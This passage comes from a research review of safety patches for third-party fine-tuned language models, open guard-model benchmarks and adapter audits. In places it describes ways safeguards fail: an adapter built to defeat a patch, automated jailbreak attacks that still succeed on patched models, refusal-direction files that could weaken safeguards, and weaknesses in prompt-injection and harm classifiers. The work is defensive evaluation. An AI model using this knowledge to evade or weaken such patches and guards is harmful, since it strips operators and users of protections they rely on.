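Arazzi and colleagues tested NeWTral on 14 adapters from Hugging Face as well as on their own. The share of harmful answers fell by 14 points on the Hugging Face adapters, from 49.2% to 34.9%, compared with 57 points on their own. Twelve of the 14 improved, and the other two became somewhat worse, apparently because NeWTral couldn't translate many of their matrices. Five of the 14 had been made for instruct models but were tested on pretrained ones, so the results don't show exactly what users of those adapters would get.

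Researchers also often weaken the model's safety deliberately in these experiments. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that harmless training data didn't consistently weaken safety, so they added unsafe examples to create damage they could repair. Most people who publish a coding or medical model presumably don't do this. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on clean chat summaries, the attack success rate was only 7.3%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 7.0% but also lowered the summary score by 1.4 points, so the user would have been better off without the patch.

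The tests also cover only some of the kinds of models people upload. Nearly all of them used a LoRA adapter trained once on a known model, while many published models are merges, full fine-tunes or fine-tunes of other fine-tunes. A publisher might also deliberately try to defeat a patch. In one experiment, an adapter designed to defeat NeWTral still complied with 85% of harmful requests after translation, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version of the same adapter.

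## Safety patches tested on fine-tunes by strangers

Someone who downloads a fine-tune from a hub needs a patch that works on a model its makers did not train. Such models are harder to repair. The patch by Arazzi and colleagues helped adapters from Hugging Face far less than adapters made in their own laboratory.

*Safety Direction Adapter* reports what seems to be the broadest test of this kind so far. A team at NICT tried its patch on the same published fine-tunes it had audited.

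### A refusal direction stored as an adapter

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The NICT researchers gave the instruct model about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and recorded these numbers just before it began to answer. In each layer, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting vector, v, is roughly the direction in which the model's internal state moves when it is about to refuse. Computing v for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single older data-centre chip.

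The patch then changes the two matrices in each layer that write results back into the model's internal state:

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Here vᵀW measures how much of each column of W lies along v, and λ sets how much of that to add. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), λ = 0.2 and W has a single column (1, 2), the amount along v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and a fifth of that is 0.44. The patch adds 0.44 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.264, 0.352) to the column, making it (1.264, 2.352). The part along v grows by a fifth, from 2.2 to 2.64, and the part at right angles to v stays the same.

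The patch therefore amplifies the layer's existing output along the refusal direction, so it changes very little on prompts that produce almost no signal in that direction.

Every column of ΔW is a multiple of v, so the change has rank 1. Standard software can therefore load it as a LoRA adapter and remove it. The researchers made one adapter per instruct model and loaded the same file onto every fine-tune of that model. They lowered λ from 1 when the answers to a small set of prompts became nonsense, and settled on 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. They didn't adjust λ for individual fine-tunes, because a user would then have to do the same.

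### RESTA and SafetyLock

The researchers compared their patch with two older ones. The first is RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, built from the difference between an instruct model and a deliberately less safe copy of it:

δ = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

θ' = θ + γδ

Each θ stands for all the weights of a model, and γ is usually 0.5. Like SafeGene, RESTA adds a fixed safety update to any fine-tune of the same model. It can change almost every weight because, unlike the NICT patch, it isn't limited to one direction per layer.

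Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained on code, maths and instructions in three languages. RESTA reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% for LoRA fine-tunes and from 9.2% to 1.5% for full fine-tunes, with only small losses in task performance.

SafetyLock, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, acts on attention heads, the small units in each layer that decide which earlier words matter for the next one. For each head, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers (24 in Llama-3-8B) and calculated the average difference θ between the two kinds of answer. While the model runs, SafetyLock adds this amount to the output of each chosen head:

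ασθ

α sets the strength, and σ reflects how much the head's activity normally varies along θ. The added amount is the same for every prompt, whether harmful or harmless, whereas the effect of the NICT patch depends on the prompt.

SafetyLock cut the attack success rate from 42.9% to 0.2% on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned on Alpaca. The patched model gave normal answers to 98.1% of 500 Alpaca prompts, compared with 99.4% without the patch. These prompts were everyday instructions, which even an overcautious model would mostly answer, so the small drop is weak evidence that the patch causes little over-refusal.

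### The three patches on eight Llama models

The NICT researchers tried all three patches on the eight models that they had compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used one fixed strength for each patch and the same four areas as in their audit. Higher scores are better, and the numbers in brackets are changes from the unpatched models:

| Area | Unpatched | NICT patch | RESTA | SafetyLock | Instruct model |
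|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50.9 | 59.3 (+8.5) | 56.7 (+5.9) | 56.6 (+5.8) | 55.8 |
| Cyber misuse | 56.1 | 59.1 (+2.9) | 58.4 (+2.2) | 60.7 (+4.6) | 61.0 |
| Over-refusal (harmless requests answered) | 30.0 | 27.9 (−2.1) | 31.6 (+1.6) | 16.2 (−13.8) | 27.4 |
| General ability | 7.3 | 7.3 (0.0) | 6.8 (−0.5) | 1.1 (−6.2) | 16.9 |
| Average | 36.1 | 38.4 (+2.3) | 38.4 (+2.3) | 33.6 (−2.4) | 40.2 |

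All three patches made the models safer on average than Meta's instruct model. SafetyLock was level with RESTA on safety, but it nearly halved the share of harmless requests that the models answered. Models patched with SafetyLock scored 1.1 for general ability, far below what guessing would give on a four-option exam, so they must often have failed to choose an option at all. A lower α might have avoided much of this. The researchers didn't look for the best setting, and a strength that suits the 8-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' tests may be too high for a 1-billion-parameter model.

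The NICT patch and RESTA are harder to rank. The NICT patch leads by 2.6 points on safety, but its makers extracted v from other prompts in the same benchmarks they tested on. This gave it an advantage over RESTA and SafetyLock, which used data that their own makers had released. The NICT judges also disagreed so often that rescoring with a single judge could erase the patch's safety gain. The 2.6-point lead is therefore no reason to prefer the NICT patch to RESTA, though SafetyLock's 13.8-point fall is probably too large to be an artefact.

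The researchers also tried making v from the average over all prompts, without subtracting a harmless average. With the same layers and strength, safety fell by 2.4 points instead of rising by 8.5, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts matters for safety. Another version without the contrast raised the four-area average by 2.1 points, almost as much as the main version did, so the contrast matters less for that average. A gain of about two points there is weak evidence that a patch works as intended.

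### Fine-tunes that got worse

The average gain of 2.3 points hides large differences between models. The middle column of this table shows how far each model was above or below the instruct model before patching, averaged over the four areas:

| Model | Compared with instruct model | Change with NICT patch |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's pretrained Llama | −15.5 | +6.1 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.3 | +6.5 |
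| APIGen-FC (calling software tools) | −3.9 | +4.1 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software tools) | −3.8 | +5.7 |
| A model with its refusals removed | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| code-instruct | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +3.0 | −1.8 |
| CyberXP | +3.7 | −1.1 |

The four models that had lost the most gained between 4 and 6.5 points. Three of the other four got worse, including the two that had been better than the instruct model before the patch. This makes sense because the patch pushes models towards the instruct model's behaviour, and a model that already refuses well has little to gain from that. Chance may exaggerate the pattern, though. If the test happened to score an unpatched model too low, both its loss and its later gain would look larger than they were.

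Two of the biggest gains came from Meta's pretrained model and from Aegis, which probably started from pretrained weights. The patch added refusals that neither model had before. The five fine-tunes that appear to descend from the instruct model gained 1.6 points on average.

The four small Qwen fine-tunes gained 2.8 points on average, but they don't follow the pattern in the Llama table. Sushi-Coder had lost the most of the four and regained only 0.1 points. This family's main problem is over-refusal, which a patch that strengthens refusal is unlikely to solve. The share of harmless requests that the models answered fell another 1.9 points, to 24.4%. A much stronger version of the patch, with λ = 1 and a single direction for all layers, raised the cyber misuse score by 26.8 points but left the models answering only 4.6% of harmless requests.

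### Larger models

On the four models with 8 billion parameters, the patch raised the average scores for safety by 1.3 points, cyber misuse by 3.9 and general ability by 1.6, but the share of harmless requests answered fell by 4.4 points. The average over these four areas rose by 0.6 points. Most of the gain came from one model, which its maker had trained on data labelled as harmful. That model gained 5.8 points, while the other three changed by +0.1, −0.8 and −2.8.

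The four Qwen3.5-27B derivatives gained 5.6 points on safety and 3.1 on cyber misuse, but they lost 7.6 points on answering harmless requests and 2.5 on general ability, so their average score fell by 0.4. The safety gain is fairly believable, because this was the only one of the four groups in which each judge's scores separately showed a gain. The loss of ability deserves more weight than in the small models, which could hardly do the exam even before patching. One of the four derivatives is a coding model that its maker had pruned, and some of its matrices no longer matched the adapter's shape, so only part of the patch loaded.

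Across all 20 models, of every size, ten improved by more than a point on the four-area average, three barely changed and seven got worse. The average counts a point of over-refusal the same as a point of safety, so whether the result is acceptable depends on the use. A company that runs a public chatbot might accept the trade-off at 27 billion parameters, but a security team whose legitimate questions often sound dangerous probably wouldn't. Either can test the model with and without the adapter, and remove the adapter if the result is worse. The researchers recommend this paired test before any high-stakes use.

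### How the harmless prompts change the result

Some of the losses came from the choice of harmless prompts. For the main version of the patch, the researchers took these prompts from the over-refusal and general-ability benchmarks. Subtracting the average for these prompts makes v point away from them, and the researchers suspected that this made the patched models worse at the tasks in those benchmarks.

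They tested the idea on two models that had done badly, replacing the harmless prompts with 2,427 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and leaving everything else the same:

| Model | Harmless prompts | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Benchmarks | +0.5 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Alpaca | +1.1 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
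| Harmful-data fine-tune (Qwen) | Benchmarks | +4.6 | +1.4 | −4.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Harmful-data fine-tune (Qwen) | Alpaca | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +2.8 |

With the Alpaca prompts, both models refused fewer harmless requests than before patching, though the Qwen model kept only about a third of its safety gain. This is somewhat surprising, because one might expect harmless prompts that sound dangerous to best teach a patch what not to refuse.

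The result suggests that choosing better prompts could partly fix over-refusal without requiring anything more from the user. But the researchers tested this on only two small models, which they chose because the original patch worked poorly on them. The new prompts could still make results worse on models where the old ones worked well, and nobody has tested them at 27 billion parameters, where over-refusal rose the most.

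### Does the instruct model's direction still fit?

A patch taken from the instruct model relies on a stranger's fine-tune still representing refusal in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues found that this held in their own fine-tunes, where the signals of the most informative attention head hardly changed. But *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifted steadily during fine-tuning in three widely used models. The shift was largest early on, and the drift was strong in the layers closest to the output.

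In the NICT study's Llama family, the similarity between a published fine-tune's refusal direction and the instruct model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but it didn't predict whether the patch would help. Aegis had the lowest similarity and gained 6.5 points, while Vikhr-Instruct had a similarity of 0.98 and lost 1.8. Aegis is an imperfect example because it often failed to give coherent answers, but Meta's pretrained model also gained 6.1 points with a similarity of only 0.40.

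Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They studied a published medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the layer they wanted to patch wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than the same layer in the original model. This loss came almost entirely from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. A patch could compensate by amplifying the remaining signal.

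They also compared two sources for the direction, using the same equation as the NICT patch. Under an automated attack, the medical model complied with 31% of harmful requests without a patch, 25% with its own direction and 4% with the instruct model's direction. The instruct model's direction responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while the medical model's own direction responded almost equally to both. This detailed result covers only one model, so it shows that an old direction can still fit after fine-tuning, but not how often.

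### Patches that adjust to each fine-tune

The NICT patch has the same strength on every model, which may be why it did too much to some and too little to others. Chhabra and colleagues' own patch, SPECTRA, adds two refinements:

W' = W + αr(rᵀW̃)

The instruct model's refusal direction r corresponds to v, and α corresponds to λ. W̃ is a reduced version of W that keeps only the kinds of output most active on harmful text. Using W̃ should leave responses to harmless prompts unchanged more reliably than using all of W. The researchers chose α and the size of W̃ separately for each model.

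SPECTRA was tested on five published fine-tunes, which were medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and medical and financial versions of Gemma-2-9B. The tests included harmful questions from each model's field, although the patch used no data from those fields. Harmful answers fell from 71.8% to 7.0% for the financial Gemma model, from 28.8% to 11.6% for the medical Llama model and from 17.0% to 6.5% for the legal Llama model. The financial Llama model improved only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

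These gains are much larger than the NICT patch's, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.2 points on average. However, Chhabra and colleagues measured over-refusal with 1,000 Alpaca prompts, the same kind of easy test that made SafetyLock look harmless. The tuning also makes the results less useful for predicting performance on other models. Someone with a sixth model would need time and a set of safety tests to find good settings for it.

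*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength by a formula instead. Its safety vector, like RESTA's, is the difference between an aligned model and a less safe copy, though it trains the copy in a way meant to separate safety from other skills. It then scales the vector to a tenth of the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the model. In each layer, it multiplies the scaled vector by e⁻ˢ, where s measures how much the safety vector overlaps with the fine-tune's own change. A layer with no overlap gets the full amount, and one with s = 1 gets about 37%. The calculation needs the pretrained weights but none of the fine-tune's training data.

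Wu and colleagues compared this patch with older ones on three published Llama 3 fine-tunes. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, which was 3.0% for Meta's instruct model:

| | Coding model | Maths model | Biomedical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 80.2% | 47.1% | 8.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8% | 57.6% | 4.8% |
| RESTA | 2.0% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
| EnchTable | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

RESTA worked very well on two of the models but nearly tripled the third's unsafe answers. Safe LoRA failed on a different one of the three. A user who had seen only the coding results would not have known about either failure. EnchTable was the only one of these patches that helped all three models, but its makers ran the comparison, and three models are a small sample. The NICT patch would probably also have looked reliable if its makers had tested only the five Llama models that improved.

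### Determined attackers and the release of patch files

The NICT tests used fixed prompts, some of them disguised, that nobody had adapted to the patched models, whereas a determined attacker would keep changing a request until something worked. SPECTRA's makers ran automated attacks of this kind. The most powerful one succeeded on at most 1% of requests to the patched Gemma models, but still on 43% and 47% of those to the legal and financial Llama models. The NICT patch might do better or worse against such attacks, and its makers leave that test to future work.

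All of these patches are meant for organisations that host the model and let other people send it messages, since anyone who has the weights can leave the patch out.

The NICT researchers favour a staged release with a misuse review over publishing everything at once, because the same files could be used to weaken a model's safeguards. They plan to publish the code and tests if a venue accepts the paper. The code for RESTA, SafetyLock and EnchTable is already public. SafetyLock's makers have also released ready-made directions, including those for Llama-3.2-1B that caused a lot of over-refusal in the NICT comparison.

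## Comparative tests of open guard models

A clinic that has downloaded someone else's medical fine-tune can run a guard model alongside it instead of patching its weights. By 2026, there were dozens of guard models to choose from.

### How a guard decides

Most open guards are language models trained to classify messages instead of answering them. An application can send the guard a user's prompt before the main model receives it, or the prompt and the main model's answer before the user sees the answer. The guard labels the message "safe" or "unsafe", and some guards add a category of harm. The application can then block, refuse or rewrite the message.

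The verdict comes from a probability. If u and s are the guard's internal scores for the words "unsafe" and "safe", the probability that the text is unsafe is:

p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

The guard flags the text if p is above a threshold, usually 0.5. With u = 1 and s = 2, p is about 0.27, so the text passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.2. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful text but also more harmless text.

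Suppose an application receives 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are harmful. An invented guard might perform like this at two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 47 of 50 (94%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 95 of 950 (10%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Flagged prompts that are harmful | 33% | 68% |
| F1 score | 49% | 73% |

The low threshold catches seven more harmful prompts at the price of 76 more false alarms. Two thirds of what it flags is harmless, because harmless prompts are so much more common. The F1 score, which many guard comparisons report, combines the share of harmful prompts caught, R, with the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful, P:

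F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

### Do outside guards match those of the large developers?

Several large companies publish guard models, including Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard). The non-profit Allen Institute for AI made WildGuard, and academic researchers made PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. Small companies and pairs of researchers also publish guard models. Outside groups usually start from a large developer's model (WildGuard is based on one from Mistral), so they mostly contribute the training data and method.

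The best evidence comes from evaluators with no guard model of their own to promote. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a collaboration with the French non-profit CeSIA, compared 33 systems, including general-purpose models asked to act as guards. Its main test has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. Another test has 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of prompts and answers. The researchers ran both tests five times.

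*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and on answers and written reasoning from four models, two of which had been modified to remove refusals. Three large language models labelled each text by majority vote. People intervened only when no model in the majority had quoted a passage that actually appeared in the text.

The two studies use different measures, so the columns below are comparable only from top to bottom:

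| Guard | Maker | Harmful prompts caught (Waibl and colleagues) | Harmful answers caught (same study) | F1 on prompts (Wu and colleagues) | F1 on answers (same study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Academic researchers | 92.9% | 94.3% | 91.2% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 92.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 94.9% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | OpenAI | 89.0% | 90.2% | 87.0% | 81.4% |
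| Nemotron guard 8B | Nvidia | 87.6% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 80.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 70.4% | 82.3% | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | 18.3% | 18.0% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

The best outside guards perform about as well as those of the large developers on ordinary harmful requests. PolyGuard was two points behind Qwen3Guard on the BELLS-O prompts, a statistically significant gap, but the difference on answers was not significant. On the TRACE prompts, PolyGuard had the highest score of all 18 guards. WildGuard, from 2024, scored higher than Meta's 2025 guard in every column. Scores vary far more among the large companies' guards than between the best of them and PolyGuard, so a guard's quality is hard to judge from how well known its maker is.

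PIGuard, another academic project, did well at detecting prompt injection, the use of text meant to override a model's instructions. It caught 92.1% of the injections in BELLS-O and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught about 58% of the injections. PIGuard did much worse at detecting disguised harmful requests, flagging 58.5% of harmless requests written in a similar style. General-purpose models did better at this task. GPT-5.2, for example, caught about 90% of the harmful requests and flagged 16% of the harmless ones.

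### Guards that read a written policy

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma work with fixed categories of harm. ShieldGemma's four are sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A gaming forum that wants to catch posts about cheating would have to retrain such a guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the research model DynaGuard instead take a policy that the operator writes and supplies with each conversation, so the forum could change what its guard flags by editing a paragraph of text.

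*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards follow such policies. The researchers work at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, and their comparison includes a ByteDance language model but no ByteDance guard. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The easiest has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. In one example, a chatbot may normally discuss research that includes location data, but a further rule requires written consent if the user says the work is only for research. The hardest policy has about 33 rules, written in invented terminology so that a guard can't rely on prior knowledge.

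A guard succeeds only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven of them. The researchers gave some models the whole policy at once. Most of the guards can't return a list of rules, so they judged one rule at a time:

| Model | Method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
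| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores understate the guards' accuracy on individual rules, because a guard must judge all 16 rules correctly to get a case right. A guard that judged each rule correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 44% of cases (0.95¹⁶). The larger gpt-oss-safeguard is therefore probably right about most individual rules. By the same calculation, DynaGuard's 6.5% corresponds to about 84% per rule. The answer key also contains some errors, since language models produced it and experts who checked a sample agreed with it a little over 90% of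 the time.

OpenAI's guards clearly outperform the outside ones here. Size may explain part of the gap, since even the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has more than twice as many parameters as DynaGuard or FlexGuard. The most useful result for an operator is the increase from 2.0% to 42.3% when the larger gpt-oss-safeguard judged rules one at a time. Short, separate checks work much better than one long policy, but they require 16 to 33 calls per conversation.

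### Comparisons by a guard's own makers

Makers often publish larger comparisons than independent evaluators do, but they choose the tests and usually know their own model's best settings. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their guard with 34 others. Their small company, HiveTraceLab, made it by training a LoRA adapter on Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B for Russian and English, then merging the adapter into the weights. It came third overall and fifth when they left out three test sets they had written themselves, which is still impressive for such a small model.

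They also checked for contamination, meaning test questions that appear in the training data. A guard trained on a question and its label may simply have memorized the label. They searched for exact copies and for test items that shared many three-word sequences with the training data. At least 27.1% of their Russian prompt-injection test overlapped with the training data. The guard caught 99.9% of the attacks in that test, but the researchers warn against treating this as an independent estimate of how well it would catch new ones.

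Overlap with the training data doesn't always raise a score. On Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 test, 21.3% of the prompts overlapped, but removing the exact copies changed the F1 score by only 0.0001. The search can also miss contamination because it can't match translated sentences. The English prompt-injection test is a translation of the same source items as the Russian one, but its measured overlap was 0.07%.

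Oblakov and colleagues could audit only their own training data. They warn that part of the training data for Nvidia's Nemotron guard came from Aegis 2.0 and overlaps with the test. Most other makers' data is unknown, so a clean-looking score for a competitor is not evidence that its makers avoided such overlap.

The guard did worse on a set of 156 Russian dialogues that the company had put aside before development. It flagged 40 of the 71 safe answers (56%), including 22 refusals, compared with 4% and 19% on the two sets of answers that had guided development. The reserved answers were few and were unusual role-play replies, but an operator can't assume that the lower rates will hold on unfamiliar text.

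Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, report an average F1 score of 84.9% for their 8B guard, compared with 84.5% for the best version of Qwen3Guard. Their training data includes the training portions of four datasets whose test portions they used for the comparison. This teaches a guard how those datasets separate safe from unsafe content, although it isn't contamination. They report no search for overlap between their training data and the test questions. The 0.4-point lead is therefore weak evidence that RealGuard is better, though it suggests that an academic group can make a guard of about the same quality.

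Independent tests can also favour particular guards by accident. YuFeng-XGuard 8B, another Alibaba guard, had the highest score in TRACE on both answers and reasoning. All of TRACE's unsafe prompts came from a collection called S-Eval, and five of the people who made S-Eval also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. This doesn't prove that they trained the guard on those prompts, but it seems likely that the guard had an advantage. In the comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, even the 0.6B version of YuFeng-XGuard caught 95% of S-Eval's disguised requests, while the much larger Qwen3Guard 8B caught 68%.

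In an early run of Waibl and colleagues' test, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model could recognise the style of a related model. After they had another model paraphrase the 380 synthetic prompts, the small model's score fell to 94% and no other system's score changed much.

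### Answers and reasoning

Judging an answer can be harder than judging a prompt, because a harmful question may get a safe refusal. The 18 guards in TRACE averaged F1 scores of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on written reasoning. WildGuard fell from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on reasoning. An operator who shows users a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that a good prompt filter will also work on that reasoning.

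BELLS-O reports better results, with Llama Guard 4 catching more harmful answers than harmful prompts. But every harmful prompt in the answer test comes with a harmful answer, so a guard could do well by judging only the prompt.

Some guards appear to rely on the user's prompt when judging an answer. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the prompt improperly changed a guard's verdict on an answer. This happened in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and 6% for their own LLaDA-Guard. A guard with this flaw might block a model's polite refusal because the user's prompt was alarming.

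### Languages other than English

Guards trained mainly on English can lose a lot of accuracy in other languages. On the public Aya collection of harmful prompts, WildGuard caught 90.9% in English but 73.6% in Russian, according to Oblakov and colleagues. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a specialist guard for Russian, caught 95.2% of the Russian prompts, only slightly more than the 92.6% caught by the smallest Qwen3Guard, a multilingual model. Its makers' own Russian tests show a larger advantage.

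In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 57.4% in Chinese and 69.1% in English. Wu and colleagues sampled the prompts in each language separately instead of translating them, so the Chinese ones may have been easier. These results are weak evidence of how guards perform in languages with less training data, where an outside group's local knowledge might be most valuable.

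### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

In BELLS-O, WildGuard flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts and Qwen3Guard flagged none. The researchers had excluded borderline prompts, so these were clearly harmless. Lek and colleagues used a harder test, PHTest, which includes harmless questions such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard blocked 23.0% of them and Qwen3Guard 8B blocked 19.8%.

Llama Guard 4, which missed many harmful requests in BELLS-O, let through 93.2% of the PHTest prompts, while IBM's small Granite Guardian 2B let through only 27.9%. For a pharmacy, whose customers ask many alarming but legitimate questions, this difference could matter more than a few percentage points in the detection rate.

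LLaDA-Guard let through 87.9%, the best result among the guards that were also strongest at detecting harm. It works differently from most guards. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well each label helps it to predict them:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means that the words fit the "unsafe" label better. Lek and colleagues argue that this scoring method makes the guard's judgment depend on the whole text, whereas an ordinary guard may react to one alarming phrase. The result fits that explanation, but the guard's makers ran the comparison themselves.

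### Why rankings change between benchmarks

The same guard can be near the top of one table and near the bottom of another because datasets define harm differently. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial". An operator can count it as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose one), much like moving a threshold. Liu and colleagues tested both settings of the 8B version on requests:

| Dataset | Strict F1 | Loose F1 |
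|---|---|---|
| An earlier Aegis test | 91.6% | 76.2% |
| ToxicChat | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.4% | 81.2% |

The better setting depends on the test. The strict one fits how Aegis's makers labelled borderline text, and the loose one fits the other two. In BELLS-O, which has no borderline text, the loose setting would have reduced detection of harmful prompts from 94.9% to 82.3%, below gpt-oss-safeguard's rate.

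F1 scores also depend on the proportion of harmful prompts. In the invented example with 50 harmful prompts in 1,000, the high threshold had the better F1 score, 73% against 49%. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and the same error rates, the low threshold has the better score, 92% against 88%. Many benchmarks are split almost evenly, while a typical application receives far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Benchmarks can therefore give higher scores to guards that would raise too many false alarms in use.

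The choice of measure can also change how guards rank. Lek and colleagues scored guards on how well they sort texts from safest to most harmful, averaged over all thresholds, and Qwen3Guard 8B came first. By F1 score at the usual threshold of 0.5, its family came fourth, behind LLaDA-Guard, WildGuard and an Nvidia guard. The model sorted texts by harm well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it on those datasets.

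Some differences between test results may come from how the testers set up the models. ShieldGemma 2B raised no false alarms in BELLS-O but missed over 80% of harmful prompts, while in TRACE its main fault was flagging too much harmless text. The two groups may have worded its instructions or read its output differently. Its narrow categories can't fully explain the BELLS-O result, because it caught only 4% of prompts about sexual content and 3% of hate speech, both of which it is meant to detect.

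An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing two or three good guards on a few hundred of its own hand-labelled messages and using the results to choose the threshold.

### Speed and cost

Guards are usually fast enough to check every message. Waibl and colleagues timed WildGuard at 0.17 seconds per prompt and Qwen3Guard 8B at 0.19 seconds on a data-centre chip, while GPT-5.2 took about a second through OpenAI's service. The cost of running a guard depends heavily on how fully the chip is used. By their figures, checking a million prompts with Qwen3Guard would cost about $129 one at a time but only about $4 in large batches, compared with around $490 for GPT-5.2. A small clinic that gets a few messages an hour would be closer to the $129 figure, because it would pay for a chip that is mostly idle.

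A smaller guard can also run on cheaper hardware. In its makers' comparison, HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14 milliseconds per message and Qwen3Guard 8B took 153. The same HiveTraceGuard-Pro model took 33 milliseconds with different server settings, so speeds from different studies aren't comparable.

Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict are much slower than guards that don't. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner 8B took 792 milliseconds per message. RealGuard, which reasons in internal numbers instead of words, took 57 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate. It can write an explanation afterwards for anyone reviewing a decision, but its makers show an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

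### A guard works only if the operator uses it

Like safety patches, guard models do not protect against someone who downloads an uncensored model to use at home, because that person can leave the guard out.

Operators who want a guard also have to decide what happens when it stops working. Oblakov and colleagues write that the application can either let every message through or block them all until the guard is back. An hour of blocked messages would probably be acceptable for a school's homework app, but it might not be for a crisis line.

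## Checking where an adapter came from and what it does

People who download an adapter from a hub rely on the uploader to say which model it fits and what it does. They can confirm some of this by inspecting the files before running anything.

### Two checks on an adapter's files

*Audit Before You Merge* proposes two simple checks, one of which compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the model the user intends to run. The names must match exactly, so an adapter for Llama 3 fails the check if the user has Llama 3.1.

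The other check measures the total size of the weight change. An adapter adds sBA to each matrix it modifies, and the size of all these changes together, called the norm, is:

N = √(Σ ‖sBA‖²)

Here ‖sBA‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the change to one matrix, and Σ adds these sums over every modified matrix. An adapter passes if N is greater than 1. The check uses the product BA because a large B with a small A can produce the same change as a small B with a large A.

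An adapter with a norm near zero does practically nothing. LoRA training starts with B at zero, so such a file might come from a training run that had barely begun. The researchers found a supposed coding adapter for Llama 3.1 with a norm of 0.02, compared with 1.1 to 16.6 for four adapters that passed. The coding adapter changed no test score by more than half a point. An empty safety patch would be worse than an empty coding adapter, because the operator would believe that the model had been repaired.

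The threshold of 1 is somewhat arbitrary. According to the paper, any value from 0.1 to 1.5 would have accepted the same four adapters, but one of them has a norm of 1.07 and would fail at 1.5. The norm also tends to be smaller when an adapter modifies fewer or smaller matrices, so a light but genuine adapter could fail.

### Why only 6 of 80 adapters passed

To see how common these problems are, the researchers searched Hugging Face for LoRA adapters for two models, shuffled the results and took 40 for each:

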